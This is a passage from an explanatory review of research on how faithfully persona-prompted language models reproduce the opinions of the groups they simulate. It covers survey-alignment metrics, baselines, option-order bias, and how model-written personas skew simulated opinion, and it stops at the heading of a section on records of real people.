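# How faithfully language-model personas speak for the groups they simulate

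## What it means for a simulated group to be faithful

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, will answer a question as a nurse, a pensioner in Texas or the owner of a small shop if the user tells it to. This instruction is called a persona prompt. Social scientists use persona prompts to simulate survey respondents, companies use them to try out products, and people who write policies or build AI systems use them to get criticism of a draft before anyone it affects has seen it. All these uses assume that the simulated answers resemble what people in the group think. The usual word for this resemblance is fidelity, which covers several things, some much harder to achieve than others.

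### A draft and its simulated critics

*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024) describes a software library in which several copies of a model comment on one another's work. In one experiment, a model was asked to describe a charter school (publicly funded but independently run) that liberal American parents would choose for their children. Three more copies, each playing a liberal parent, criticised the description separately. A final copy, with no persona, then rewrote it using the three critiques.

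A persona prompt for one of those parents might look like this. The wording is an illustration and does not come from the experiment.

> You are a 38-year-old mother of two in Columbus, Ohio. You work as a dental hygienist, rent your home and call yourself a liberal. Below is a description of a new charter school. Say what would make you hesitate to send your child there, and why. Do not be polite for the sake of it.

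The opening sentences describe the person and the rest sets the task. The last line is there because Ashkinaze and colleagues noticed, while developing the library, that models kept to their personas better when the instructions warned against being "overly polite".

Each simulated parent here is a persona critic, a model prompted with a persona to object to, rate or comment on a text, a plan or another model's answer. Liberal parents are the stakeholder group, meaning people who share a demographic trait or a role and are affected by what the critics judge. In another example from the library, an email about a workplace incident goes to personas of a woman, a public relations officer, a human resources manager and a new employee who is unsure about the job. The other three receive the woman's comments before they answer, which gives her view more weight.

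In the charter-school loop, simulated objections replace a public meeting or questionnaire, and no real parent takes part. Ashkinaze and colleagues later asked 20 liberal parents to compare pairs of descriptions, and 69% of the time the parents preferred the one that had gone through simulated criticism to the one written without it. This is decent evidence that the loop made the text more attractive to its audience. It doesn't show that real parents would have raised the same objections, because a draft can improve in response to criticism that nobody in the group would have made.

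### Five meanings of "faithful"

Suppose that 100 real parents rate the school on a scale from 1 to 5, and 100 simulated parents do the same.

At a minimum, the simulated group's average answer should match the real group's. Suppose 50 of the real parents rate the school 1 and the other 50 rate it 5, for an average of 3. If every simulated parent answers 3, the averages match and the simulation is perfect by this test. That is enough for some purposes, such as finding out whether liberal parents like the school less than conservative parents do.

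A school board that saw only those threes would conclude that parents are lukewarm, when half of them would refuse to enrol a child. To reveal this, the simulation has to reproduce the full spread of answers, meaning the share of parents who choose each point on the scale. Matching the spread guarantees a matching average, but the hundred identical threes match the average without matching the spread.

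A faithful simulation also reproduces which opinions go together. Suppose that, out of 100 real parents, 50 object to a longer school day and the same 50 object to uniforms. Among 100 simulated parents, 50 also object to each, but the two objections are independent, so 25 parents object to both, 25 to neither, 25 only to the longer day, and 25 only to uniforms. The simulation matches the real parents exactly on each question, but it would mislead the board. The board might drop the uniforms and expect half of the parents who objected to them to have no complaint left, when all of those parents also object to the longer day.

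Researchers usually study this with a silicon sample, a set of simulated survey respondents, each produced by a persona prompt. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tests OpenAI's GPT 5.4, compares a quick and a slow way of generating the sample, and uses the term "relational fidelity". Both kinds of sample diverged meaningfully from the human ones.

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured how closely people's opinions on different questions are related. They wrote a persona from the attributes of each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey in 28 countries, and had two models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini) answer 15 attitude questions as that person. They then estimated how many independent patterns are needed to describe the answers. This number would be 15 if the answers to different questions were unrelated,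 and 1 if a single attitude determined them all. It was 9.7 for the real respondents and 5.0 and 5.3 for the models, which means the simulated answers to different questions were more closely related than the real ones.

Simulating a particular person accurately is harder still. If we shuffled the real parents' completed questionnaires and assigned them to the simulated parents at random, the averages, spreads and combinations of opinions would all match, because the questionnaires are the same. But the simulated version of any given mother would hold a stranger's views. A simulated respondent built from one real person's data is called a digital twin, and the only fair way to test it is to compare its answers with that person's own.

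The study by Suchecki and Florès is such a test, and it also suggests why success with groups does not carry over to individuals. A real person's answer depends partly on what their profile predicts and partly on what the profile leaves out, such as a bad experience, a friend's influence or the mood of the day. The models roughly reproduced the predictable part and very little of the rest. Their answers correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for the profile, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none. Real people's answers correlated 0.44 with it, so the models were more typical of the profile than the people who had it. The models' answers correlated 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the matched individual.

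The personal parts of people's answers largely cancel out when averaged over many people, so a model that lacks them loses little. They matter much more for individuals, since the profile accounted for only 19% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 70% and 73% of the variation in the models' answers. Some of the shortfall is due to information missing from the profiles, because the 0.44 is also roughly the best that any prediction from them could do for individuals.

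Personas are less faithful when their profiles contain little information. Ma (2025), in *Evaluating Silicon Sampling*, simulated 6,076 respondents to a survey on facial recognition in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. When the personas included only demographic facts, agreement between simulated respondents and their real counterparts was barely better than chance.

Finally, a simulation may have to give the reasons and objections that people would give in their own words. Two mothers can both give the school a 1, one because the bus ride is too long and the other because she thinks the school will take money from the one next door. A model that predicts both scores correctly may still fail to give either reason. Someone revising a draft needs those reasons, so a persona critic that returned only a score would be of little use to them.

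In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) tested this on American federal regulation, where agencies publish proposed rules and invite public comment. Across 558 rulemakings, the researchers asked five models how the proposed rule should change. Another model judged that only 18–30% of the resulting claims matched claims in the real comments, but the match was 65–82% for style and argument framing. More than half of the models' claims addressed a topic that some commenter had raised but made a point that no commenter had made. Arguments from experience made up 0.8% of GPT-5-mini's claims, against 5.8% of the human ones.

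Telling the models to write as one of seven kinds of stakeholder changed the share of their claims that matched a real one by at most 2.2 percentage points. It raised the share of real claims they covered by 12 to 27 points, but mostly because they wrote three to six times as many claims under personas. Someone using such a panel would find more of the real objections but would also have to sort through more claims that match none. These figures may slightly understate the models' performance, because people choose whether to file a comment, and some affected people may hold views that nobody filed.

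A simulated panel can also give the right reasons without meeting the other requirements. It could list every objection that real parents have and still get the proportions badly wrong, so that a worry shared by two parents in a hundred looks as common as one shared by sixty. That error is acceptable when the panel is used to find overlooked problems, but not when it is used to decide which problem to fix first.

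### Algorithmic fidelity and its four criteria

Much of the research starts from the definition of algorithmic fidelity that Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave in *Out of One, Many*. Algorithmic fidelity is the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model's answers mirror those in the matching human groups. They tried out the idea on American political surveys with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The definition is about patterns across a group, and they state explicitly that it does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual.

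The definition assumes that a model trained on the writing of very different people has many sets of opinions rather than one, and that a suitable persona prompt selects among them. Early persona prompts did this with a short autobiography for the model to continue. One describes a young, white, upper-class man who is a strong Republican, and stops just before he gives four words for people who support the Democratic Party. GPT-3 continued with "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist".

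Argyle and colleagues took such backstories from real survey respondents, for a reason that a little probability makes clear. Write B for a person's background and V for a vote. The share of a population that votes a certain way is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

which means: take the chance of that vote for each kind of background, multiply it by how common the background is, and add up the results. People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the electorate, so a model left to itself has the wrong P(B). A representative survey supplies the right one. The other factor, P(V | B), still comes entirely from the model. A silicon sample can therefore have exactly the right mix of people in it and put the wrong words in all their mouths.

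Argyle and colleagues want evidence on four criteria before anyone relies on a model in this way:

- Readers cannot tell the model's answers from answers that people wrote (the "Social Science Turing Test").
- Readers who see only the answer can work out key facts about the persona behind it, such as its party ("backward continuity").
- The answer follows naturally from the prompt, in form, tone and content ("forward continuity").
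- The answers as a whole show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as comparable human data ("pattern correspondence").

They set no pass mark for any of these. They ask for repeated support from different data sources, different measures and many groups, and it must apply to the particular subject and groups under study. A good record on American voting would not justify conclusions about nurses' views on shift work, for example.

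The criteria are easier for persona critics to meet than they look. A comment on a federal rule can read like a human comment, suit the persona and answer the prompt, and still make a point that no real commenter made. Spangher and colleagues found roughly this, with simulated comments matching human ones much better in style than in substance. Stereotypes can even score well on backward continuity, because they are the easiest personas to recognise. Only pattern correspondence requires a comparison with what the group itself thinks, and it applies to patterns across many answers, so it is little help in judging a single objection.

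### Why give a critic an identity at all

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) reviews 15 earlier papers and sorts the reasons for prompting a model with a demographic identity into four categories. The review lays the groundwork for experiments on how models misrepresent demographic groups.

Some questions can be answered only by people with the identity being simulated. Only a woman can say what it is like to be a woman in American society today, and whatever she says is a valid answer. On other questions, such as immigration, background influences people's views, but anyone may have one. Identity can also matter when the task is subjective. Annotators who label messages as toxic are supposed to find a right answer, but who they are may affect which labels they choose. Finally, the aim may be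 wider coverage, as when a company testing a product wants a broader range of reactions than one kind of user would give.

Persona critics belong mainly under coverage. Three simulated parents are added to the loop to raise objections that the model would not have raised by itself. But as Wang and colleagues point out, different identities widen the range of answers only if identity affects the answer in one of the other three ways. In the charter-school case the link is relevance, since being a liberal parent plausibly affects what one wants from a school. If the critics were checking the description for spelling mistakes, their personas would serve no purpose.

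The underlying reason also affects how well anyone can check the critic. When identity is relevant, surveys often exist, and a developer can compare simulated opinions with real ones. But if the critic has to report what it is like to use a building in a wheelchair, the answer depends on an experience the model has never had, and the developer may be unable to tell if it sounds wrong.

How much fidelity a simulation needs depends on how its objections are used. Ashkinaze and colleagues argue that simulated people who replace real ones would need very high fidelity, while a tool that helps someone decide may need less, depending on the task. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, built a tool of the second kind for a student assembly on making a campus greener. It followed the discussion, suggested people who were missing from the room, such as local shop owners, and displayed what they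 might disagree with. The 19 delegates then argued about whether to take up the point. One of them still warned that the tool could end up "acting as a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices." A made-up objection in the assembly took up a few minutes of discussion, whereas one in the charter-school loop changes the draft without anyone reading it first.

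## Measuring agreement with a group's real answers

Polling organisations publish how thousands of people in different groups answered hundreds of questions. To check how well a model simulates one of these groups, a researcher can ask it the same questions and compare its answers with the group's. The result depends a good deal on how the researcher prompts the model and records its answers, and on how closely those answers must match the group's to count as agreement.

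### Turning a poll into a test

Much of the research builds on OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and health from 15 polls in Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. Each poll typically has thousands of respondents and records their demographics, so the researchers could calculate the share who chose each option, both in the whole sample and in each of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65. They used Pew's weights, where supplied, to correct for people who are under-represented in the sample.

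Santurkar and colleagues need the same kind of shares from the model. A language model produces text by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The researchers show the model a question with lettered options and stop where the answer should come. They take the probabilities of the option letters, ignore all other tokens, and rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to 1. A probability of 0.3 for "A" then counts as if 30% of a simulated population had chosen the first option. They leave out the option of refusing to answer because it can't be placed on a scale with the other options, and they compare refusals separately.

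The next step is to compare the two sets of shares. Most of the options form a scale, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a near miss should cost less than a wild one. The alignment score therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, W. If we imagine the respondents standing on the steps of the scale, W is the smallest average number of steps they would have to move for one set of shares to become the other. For a question with N options, W can be at most N − 1, so the score for one question is

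1 − W / (N − 1),

and the score for a whole survey is the average over its questions. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale. A model that puts all its probability on the second step scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, and one that puts it all on the fourth scores 0. A common alternative, total variation, is the share of respondents who would have to change their answer by any amount. By that measure both models are equally and completely wrong. Researchers still use both: *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) scores simulated demographic groups on five surveys with each of them.

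OpinionQA has three measures based on this score. One, representativeness, is a model's score without a persona prompt, measured against either the whole population or one group. No model can score 1 for every group, because the groups disagree with one another.

Steerability is the model's score when it answers as a member of the group. Santurkar and colleagues measured it for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They supplied the group's identity in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biographical reply, and as an instruction to pretend. For each question, they kept whichever version came closest to the group's real answers. This favours persona prompts, since someone simulating a group on a new question has no real answers to choose by. The persona's effect is the steerability score minus the score without a persona. Most of the models they tested moved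 towards the group, but only modestly.

Consistency is the share of topics on which the model best matches the same group that it best matches overall. A model that is closest to liberals overall but to conservatives on religion gets a lower score. This measure also applies to the model without a persona, and is mainly useful as a warning that a model's leaning on one subject may not carry over to another.

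### Countries instead of demographic groups

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built a similar test for countries, called GlobalOpinionQA. Its 2,556 questions come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys (2,203) and the World Values Survey (353). They put the questions to one of Anthropic's models in three ways: as written; with "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" added; and translated into Russian, Chinese or Turkish. Naming a country moved the model's answers, on average, closer to those of people in that country, but translating the questions did not.

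Instead of the Wasserstein distance they used the Jensen–Shannon distance. To calculate it, we average the two sets of shares, P and Q, into a midpoint M, and then measure how far each is from M:

JS(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M) ).

With base-2 logarithms, JS ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when they have no option in common. The similarity score is 1 − JS, averaged over the questions. It ignores the order of the options, which is appropriate for unordered choices such as political parties but loses information when the options form a scale.

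A model's average agreement across questions can improve while its answers to one question get worse. Durmus and colleagues give the example of a question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians called it morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how a Russian would respond. The country prompt moved the model in the right direction, but so far that its error on that option grew from about 30 points to 43. The model gave "morally acceptable", which 42.1% of Russians chose, a probability of 0.5%.

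### One question worked through

In a 2026 test of synthetic polling, Pew Research Center asked real and simulated Americans how well the phrase "keeps his promises" describes Donald Trump. The first two rows below show Pew's percentages. The third shows an uninformed guess that spreads the answers evenly.

| | Very well | Fairly well | Not too well | Not at all well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real adults | 16 | 22 | 21 | 40 |
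| Simulated respondents | 5 | 48 | 44 | 3 |
| Even guesser | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The percentages for real adults add up to 99, presumably because of rounding, so we first divide each by 0.99. This gives 16.2, 22.2, 21.2 and 40.4.

On an ordered scale, the easiest way to find W is to add up the shares from the left and compare the running totals. After the first three options, the totals are 16.2, 38.4 and 59.6 for real adults and 5, 53 and 97 for simulated ones. The gaps are 11.2, 14.6 and 37.4 points, which add up to 63.2, so W is 0.632 steps per respondent. The four options span three steps, so the score is 1 − 0.632/3 = 0.79. Adding the missing percentage point to any one option, instead of rescaling, also gives 0.79.

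That may sound like a decent result, but the same answers look worse by other measures, and the even guesser does better on all of them:

| Measure | Simulated respondents | Even guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment score, 1 − W/(N − 1) | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Mean error per option | 24 points | 8 points |
| Error on "very well" and "fairly well" combined | 15 points | 12 points |

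The simulated public is 53% favourable and the real public 38%, an error of 15 points. Reporting only this combined figure would miss a much larger error at the end of the scale, where 40% of real adults and 3% of simulated ones chose "not at all well".

A poor simulation can get an alignment score that looks high on this question, because even the worst possible one, in which every respondent answers "very well", scores 0.38. A score can be close to 0 only if nearly all the real answers are at one end of the scale and the simulated ones are at the other.

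The score of an even guess depends on the question. In the same table, 53% of real adults said that "a good role model" describes Trump "not at all well". An even guess scores only 0.77 on that question, against 0.90 for the simulated respondents. For "stands up for what he believes in", an even guess again scores higher, 0.89 to 0.81. Averaged over the three questions, the simulation scores 0.83, which might look like a success to a reader who didn't know that an even guess scores 0.85.

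### What to compare a score with

Beating an even guess shows that the model knows something about the question. It doesn't show that the persona helped.

Testing whether a persona improves agreement requires a no-persona control, in which the same model answers the same questions without a persona. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) used personas based on American respondents to the World Values Survey, with up to eight attributes such as age, occupation, religion and income. Two small open models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, answered 31 questions as each person, then answered again with the sentences about the person deleted and everything else unchanged. Across more than 70,000 pairs of a respondent and a question, the personas brought no clear overall improvement, and in many cases they made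 agreement significantly worse. Agreement hardly changed on most questions, and the declines were mainly on a few questions and among under-represented groups. Larger models may do better, but they would need to be tested with the same control.

A stronger baseline is to ask the model directly what percentage of the population would choose each option, without simulating anyone. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, compared this with simulated panels on survey questions that let people tick several answers. The panels had up to 500 respondents, each described by four demographic attributes. Over nine pairings of a model with a set of questions, the panels were off by an average of 12.39 percentage points per option and the direct question by 6.27, and the direct question was more accurate in all nine. Doudkin works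 for a company with a commercial interest in simulated panels, and this result goes against the way such panels are usually validated. If a model can match a published national result without simulating anyone, a panel's match with that result doesn't show that its respondents resemble real ones.

When a claim is about a particular group, the baseline should be the whole population's answers to the same question. Most groups are not very different from the country they live in, so a simulation that ignored the persona and reproduced the national average would often score well. Doudkin calculated the real answers of three narrow demographic groups from raw survey data. The national figures differed from these answers by an average of 7.00 points. The simulated respondents were off by 7.65 points, even with the better of two answer formats, and the direct question was off by 7.47.

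In thirty further groups, the national figures again matched the groups' real answers better than either model Doudkin tested. The models were fairly good at predicting which groups would be above or below the average on a given answer, but their baseline was off by more than four points. A panel like this may show that one group worries more than another about a plan without showing how many people in either group worry.

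The human data also limit how high a score can go. If we split a survey sample into two random halves and score one against the other, the result falls short of 1 by chance alone. On the "keeps his promises" question, sampling theory gives an average score of about 0.93 for two halves of 50 people and 0.98 for two halves of 500. The real ceiling is slightly higher, because a simulation is compared with the whole sample. For a group with 100 respondents, the split-half score is only 0.05 above the score for an even guess. In such a group, a difference of 0.02 between two persona prompts would mean little on one question, but it could be meaningful over hundreds of questions.

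### Option order and labels

Inferring a model's opinions from the probabilities it assigns to "A", "B" and "C" works only if the model responds to the content of the options. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested this with 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. They gave the questions to 43 models, with the options in many different orders. The largest models were from the generation of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

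If the answer options are shuffled, a model that chooses by content should pick each letter equally often. All the models substantially favoured or avoided "A", and the smaller ones, with up to a few billion parameters, did so most strongly. GPT-2 would appear to represent a population with far too many or far too few women, depending on which sex was listed first.

After averaging over all the orders to remove this bias, the models' answers were close to an even guess. Most Americans answer "no" when the census asks whether they have given birth in the past 12 months, while the question about sex divides them almost equally. Models that had only learned to continue text gave nearly even answers to both. Models with further training to follow instructions varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to an even guess than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the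 human data, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even guess on only 6 of the 25 questions.

If a model's answers are always spread fairly evenly across the options, it will seem to best represent the groups whose own answers are evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in both the census data and the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. For example, OpinionQA had found that people over 65 and widowed people were poorly represented, and these are the age group and the marital group whose answers are furthest from even.

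Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with the options in different orders and reported that their results held. The two findings are compatible, because shuffling the options removes a preference for a letter but doesn't change how evenly the answers are spread. More recent models often do the opposite and concentrate their answers on one or two options, as Pew's simulated respondents did. Their scores need the same caution, because any fixed pattern of answers will make some groups look well represented by coincidence. Reporting the score that evenly spread answers would get for each group makes such coincidences easier to spot.

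Unordered options can simply be shuffled. Shuffling would spoil a scale, but half of the simulated respondents can see it in reverse.

### Three ways to get percentages out of a model

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared token probabilities with two other methods. In one, the model writes 30 answers, as if 30 members of the group had replied. In the other, it states the percentages directly.

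They first tested a case where the prompt contained the right answer. They told a model how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities the model assigned to the tokens for heads and tails were far from the stated chance. The model came much closer when it wrote out a sequence of 30 flips or stated the probability directly.

They then used questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, and new questions about which books people would like to read. The figures below are total variation distances, so lower is better. Spreading the guess evenly across the answer options scores 0.363, and giving everyone the most popular real answer scores 0.712.

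| Model | States percentages | Writes 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

All three models score worse with token probabilities than a guess that splits answers evenly. They score better than that guess with either of the other methods, and GPT-4 moves from last place to first. Some early results that relied on token probabilities therefore probably underestimated the models' knowledge of groups. Part of the error in the middle column is unavoidable, because even 30 answers drawn from the true percentages would be off by 0.115.

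Even the best of these figures are not very impressive. Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess how various American groups had answered. On the questions that both people and GPT-4 attempted, the people's guesses were off by 0.250 and GPT-4's stated percentages by 0.204. The researchers point out that nobody would base a social survey on participants' guesses about what other people think.

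In most simulated panels, researchers ask each persona separately and count the answers instead of using any of these three methods. Asking a model the same question enough times reproduces its token probabilities, so the counts share their tendency to concentrate on one option. If a model treats every persona as having a 22% chance of a recent emergency room visit, and each persona gives the likelier answer, the panel will show no recent visits.

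Doudkin found that two of five models produced panels in which nobody reported an emergency-room visit, although about 22% of real Americans did. Of 128 answer options, counted separately for each model, 66 were never chosen by a simulated respondent. When the same personas gave a probability for each option instead of ticking boxes, every option received some probability. The average error fell by 4.5 to 7.3 points in all eight comparisons on questions that allowed multiple answers.

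On a German question that allowed at most two answers, probabilities did much worse than ticked answers for two of the three models. These two models' probabilities added up to 620% and 760%, compared with 192% for real respondents, who ticked just under two options on average. After Doudkin scaled the probabilities down to a total that the question allowed, they did better than ticked answers for these models too.

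This is a problem for anyone who uses persona critics, because critics give their objections one at a time. Asking the model what percentage of parents would object to a bus route is likely to give a better estimate than counting how many of 50 simulated parents object. But a percentage contains no reasons, so a developer who needs both the estimate and the reasons should ask for them separately.

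### Questions the model has already seen

The results of well-known surveys are on the internet, so a model may have been trained on them and could score well by reproducing a published table. Asking the model to recite the table is a poor test for this. The models Doudkin asked declined, but he notes that they might still have produced their answers by adjusting partly memorized figures.

A better check is to use results that nobody has published. To do this, Doudkin calculated results for three narrow groups from raw data, and the simulations did no better than the national figures. He also reworded all the answer options, in case the models recognised the originals, but this made little difference to which answer format performed best. Neither check is conclusive, because the questions were public. A stronger test would use a survey conducted after the model's training ended, or one that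 has never been released.

Persona critics nearly always comment on something new. No poll has asked parents about a charter school that exists only in a draft, for example. If a model scores as it does on public surveys partly because it memorized the results, it will probably do worse on new material than that score suggests.

### Matching the totals with the wrong people

All the scores so far compare groups, so they cannot show whether a model predicts an individual's answers correctly. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, test this by giving the model a real person's answers to one part of a questionnaire and having it predict that person's answers to the rest.

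The study used a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 elections. For each respondent, the prompt contained five demographic facts and the answers to 28 questions, and the model had to predict the answers to 14 more. Each of the 14 was related to at least one of the 28. For instance, someone's trust in the courts might help to predict their trust in the government. The prompt also gave the percentages for the whole population, so matching those would not have shown any predictive skill.

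The best of three language models predicted 52.1% of the answers exactly. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 46.6% of the time, so the information about the individual added 5.5 points. Another model beat that baseline by only one point. A random forest, a standard statistical method, reached 58.3% with the same information about each person, but it had learned from the complete answers of about 960 other respondents, while the language models had no such examples. Demographic facts alone barely helped, as a simpler statistical model given only those reached 47.0%.

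Accuracy varied widely between topics. The language models were right 67% of the time about which party a person thought best at improving welfare. They predicted a person's exact position on a scale from 0 (independence) to 10 (unification with China) 23% of the time, compared with 56% for the random forest. Exact matches are harder on an 11-point scale, but the random forest was tested on the same scale. Ku and colleagues had no data on how often people give the same answer when asked twice, so it is hard to say how far 52% is from the best possible result.

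Their test needs a real counterpart for every simulated respondent. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) avoid this requirement by testing whether the simulated respondents resemble real people. They treat each respondent as a list of 100 answers and measure the distance from each real person's list to the most similar simulated one. They then take the 95th percentile of these distances, to focus on the real people whom the simulation covers badly, and divide it by the same figure for distances between real people. A ratio of 1 means that the simulated sample is as close to the real people as another sample of real people would be.

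On American data from the World Values Survey, six models had ratios between 1.20 and 1.28. On a survey about the 2024 US election, their ratios were between 1.28 and 1.37. Kumagae and Kaneko also assembled artificial respondents by drawing each answer independently from the group's real percentages. These had ratios of 1.16 and 1.25, so they were closer to real respondents than the language models' simulated ones were. The language models were at somewhat of a disadvantage because they weren't given the real percentages, but correcting their percentages question by question only lowered the ratios to between 1.13 and 1.23. More capable models and longer reasoning helped in some cases, but no setting did as well as a statistical model that also reproduced which answers tend to go together.

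## How the persona is built and what each choice changes

People who build simulated panels usually can't change the model, so most of their choices concern the personas. The simplest persona is a few demographic labels. A model can expand the labels into a life story, or a researcher can base the persona on a real person's interview, survey answers or purchases. A researcher with enough survey results can also train the model itself. Using real records or training the model takes far more human data than using labels, and the extra data doesn't always make the answers more accurate.

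### Demographic labels

A label can help only if it is related to the answer. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, tested how strong that relationship usually is, using ten datasets of people's ratings of short texts, such as how toxic a tweet was or how polite an email was. They predicted each rating from facts about the rater, which were mostly demographic but in some datasets included attitudes and habits. Their regression allowed for some texts getting higher ratings from everyone. These facts accounted for between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in the ratings. For the politeness of emails, they accounted for 1.4%, while differences between the emails accounted for 44%.

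Votes in the 2012 US presidential election were much easier to predict. Facts about the voters, including their attitudes, accounted for 72% of the variation. Some of the early evidence for silicon samples came from American voting, which is close to a best case for personas. A persona critic's task is usually more like rating an email than predicting a vote.

Hu and Collier then had six large models predict 600 individual ratings from each of four datasets, with and without the facts about the rater. The gains were modest and uneven. On one set of toxicity ratings, personas reduced the average error by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, but nearly all of the reduction came from Llama-2-70B, whose error fell from 1.70 to 0.91. The other five models improved by about 0.01 on average, and GPT-4, the most accurate of the six, got slightly worse. Perhaps the persona mainly helped Llama use the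 scale more sensibly, since stronger models gained almost nothing from the same facts. GPT-4 did benefit from personas when judging whether a text was ironic.

On a set of survey questions, the accuracy of the simulated answers rose in step with how strongly the facts in the persona influenced people's real answers. The best model captured 81% of the variation that a regression fitted to the real answers could explain. Models can therefore use these facts fairly well, but on many tasks the facts predict little about people's answers. Hu and Collier suggest running the regression on a small amount of human data before paying for a large simulation. This gives a cautious estimate of how much a persona could help, because a simple regression ignores combinations of attributes.

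Adding more labels does not reliably make a persona more accurate. Taday Morocho and colleagues tested personas with up to eight facts about the respondent. Compared with using no persona, the share of answers that exactly matched the respondent's own fell from 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama-2-13B and rose from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen3-4B. Random guessing would have matched 27.3%, so the models were already 10 to 12 points better than chance without any facts about the person.

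The changes were larger in some small groups than in those totals. With personas, Llama's exact matches rose from 33% to 36% for the 45 people with the least education, but fell from 39% to 31% for people who had never had a job. A developer who checked only the total would conclude that the personas had made no difference, even though they had made Llama's answers less accurate for some groups.

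Labels are more useful for predicting how a whole group splits. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* had 30 copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet each give a percentage for each answer to a question, then averaged the results. Across five surveys, an average of 21.6% of the group's real members would have had to change their answers to match the simulation when the prompt contained nothing about the group. Adding "You are from USA" lowered this to 19.8%, and naming the group's own attribute instead, as in "You are Male", lowered it to 19.7%.

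Naming the group's attribute was hardly more useful than naming the country all the groups shared. It did better on two surveys, worse on two and equally well on one. This comparison is worth copying, because a demographic persona may beat an empty prompt only by telling the model which country the survey took place in.

### Life stories written by a model

A few labels make for a thin character, so developers often ask a model to fill in the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, call free-form descriptions the most common approach to producing personas on a large scale in industry. They compared four levels of detail:

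- Census facts only: age, sex, race and state, drawn in the combinations in which they occur in the population. No model is involved.
- Measurable facts as well, such as income, education and occupation. A model picks these from the Census Bureau's categories.
- Open-ended details as well, such as political affiliation and leisure interests, which the model words itself.
- A free description that the model writes from the census facts.

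Six open models wrote about a million personas, and models then answered questions as each one. With Llama 3.1 70B as both writer and respondent, the simulated 2024 presidential election was closest to the real result when the personas contained only census facts. The more the model had written, the further left the simulated electorate moved. When the model wrote free-form descriptions, the Democratic candidate won every state. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, even though those results were probably in the models' training data.

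We can see how this happens by extending the formula for a silicon sample. Write b for the census facts, d for the details a model adds and V for a vote. Then

P(V) = Σ P(V | b, d) × P(d | b) × P(b).

The census supplies P(b), the mix of ages, sexes, races and states. But the model now supplies P(d | b), the mix of life stories within each of those categories, and nothing ensures that this mix matches the population. Suppose half the people with a certain set of census facts are Democrats and half are Republicans, but 80% of the life stories the model writes for them describe Democrats. Even if the model predicts perfectly how each party's supporters vote, the simulated result is 80 to 20.

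Li and colleagues also had each model answer as personas that the other models had written, and the drift persisted. Prompting for neutrality made no substantial difference. Another model, Yi-34B, leaned to the right instead, so the direction depends on the model. A developer who chose Yi-34B to offset the others would still be simulating an invented population.

Adding more model-written detail also shifted opinions outside politics. Personas increasingly chose an expensive green car over a cheap one that was worse for the environment, the humanities over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no answers from real people to these questions, so they could show that the opinions shifted but not how inaccurate they became.

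The wording of the descriptions may explain why. An automated analysis found that it became more positive and more subjective as the model wrote more. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common, and hardship was largely absent. This matters for persona critics, although Li and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions. A panel of contented personas with close families will probably raise fewer objections to a new school than real parents, some of whom have just lost a job or a home.

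Model-written personas went less badly wrong in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* than in the election study. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the personas, the average mismatch with the groups' real answers was 20.6%, compared with 19.7% for a single label. The written personas did worse than the label on four surveys and better on one. The two studies used different models, questions and ways of answering, so it is hard to say which difference explains the better result. Neither study gives a reason to expect invented details to make a group's answers more accurate.

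### Records of real people

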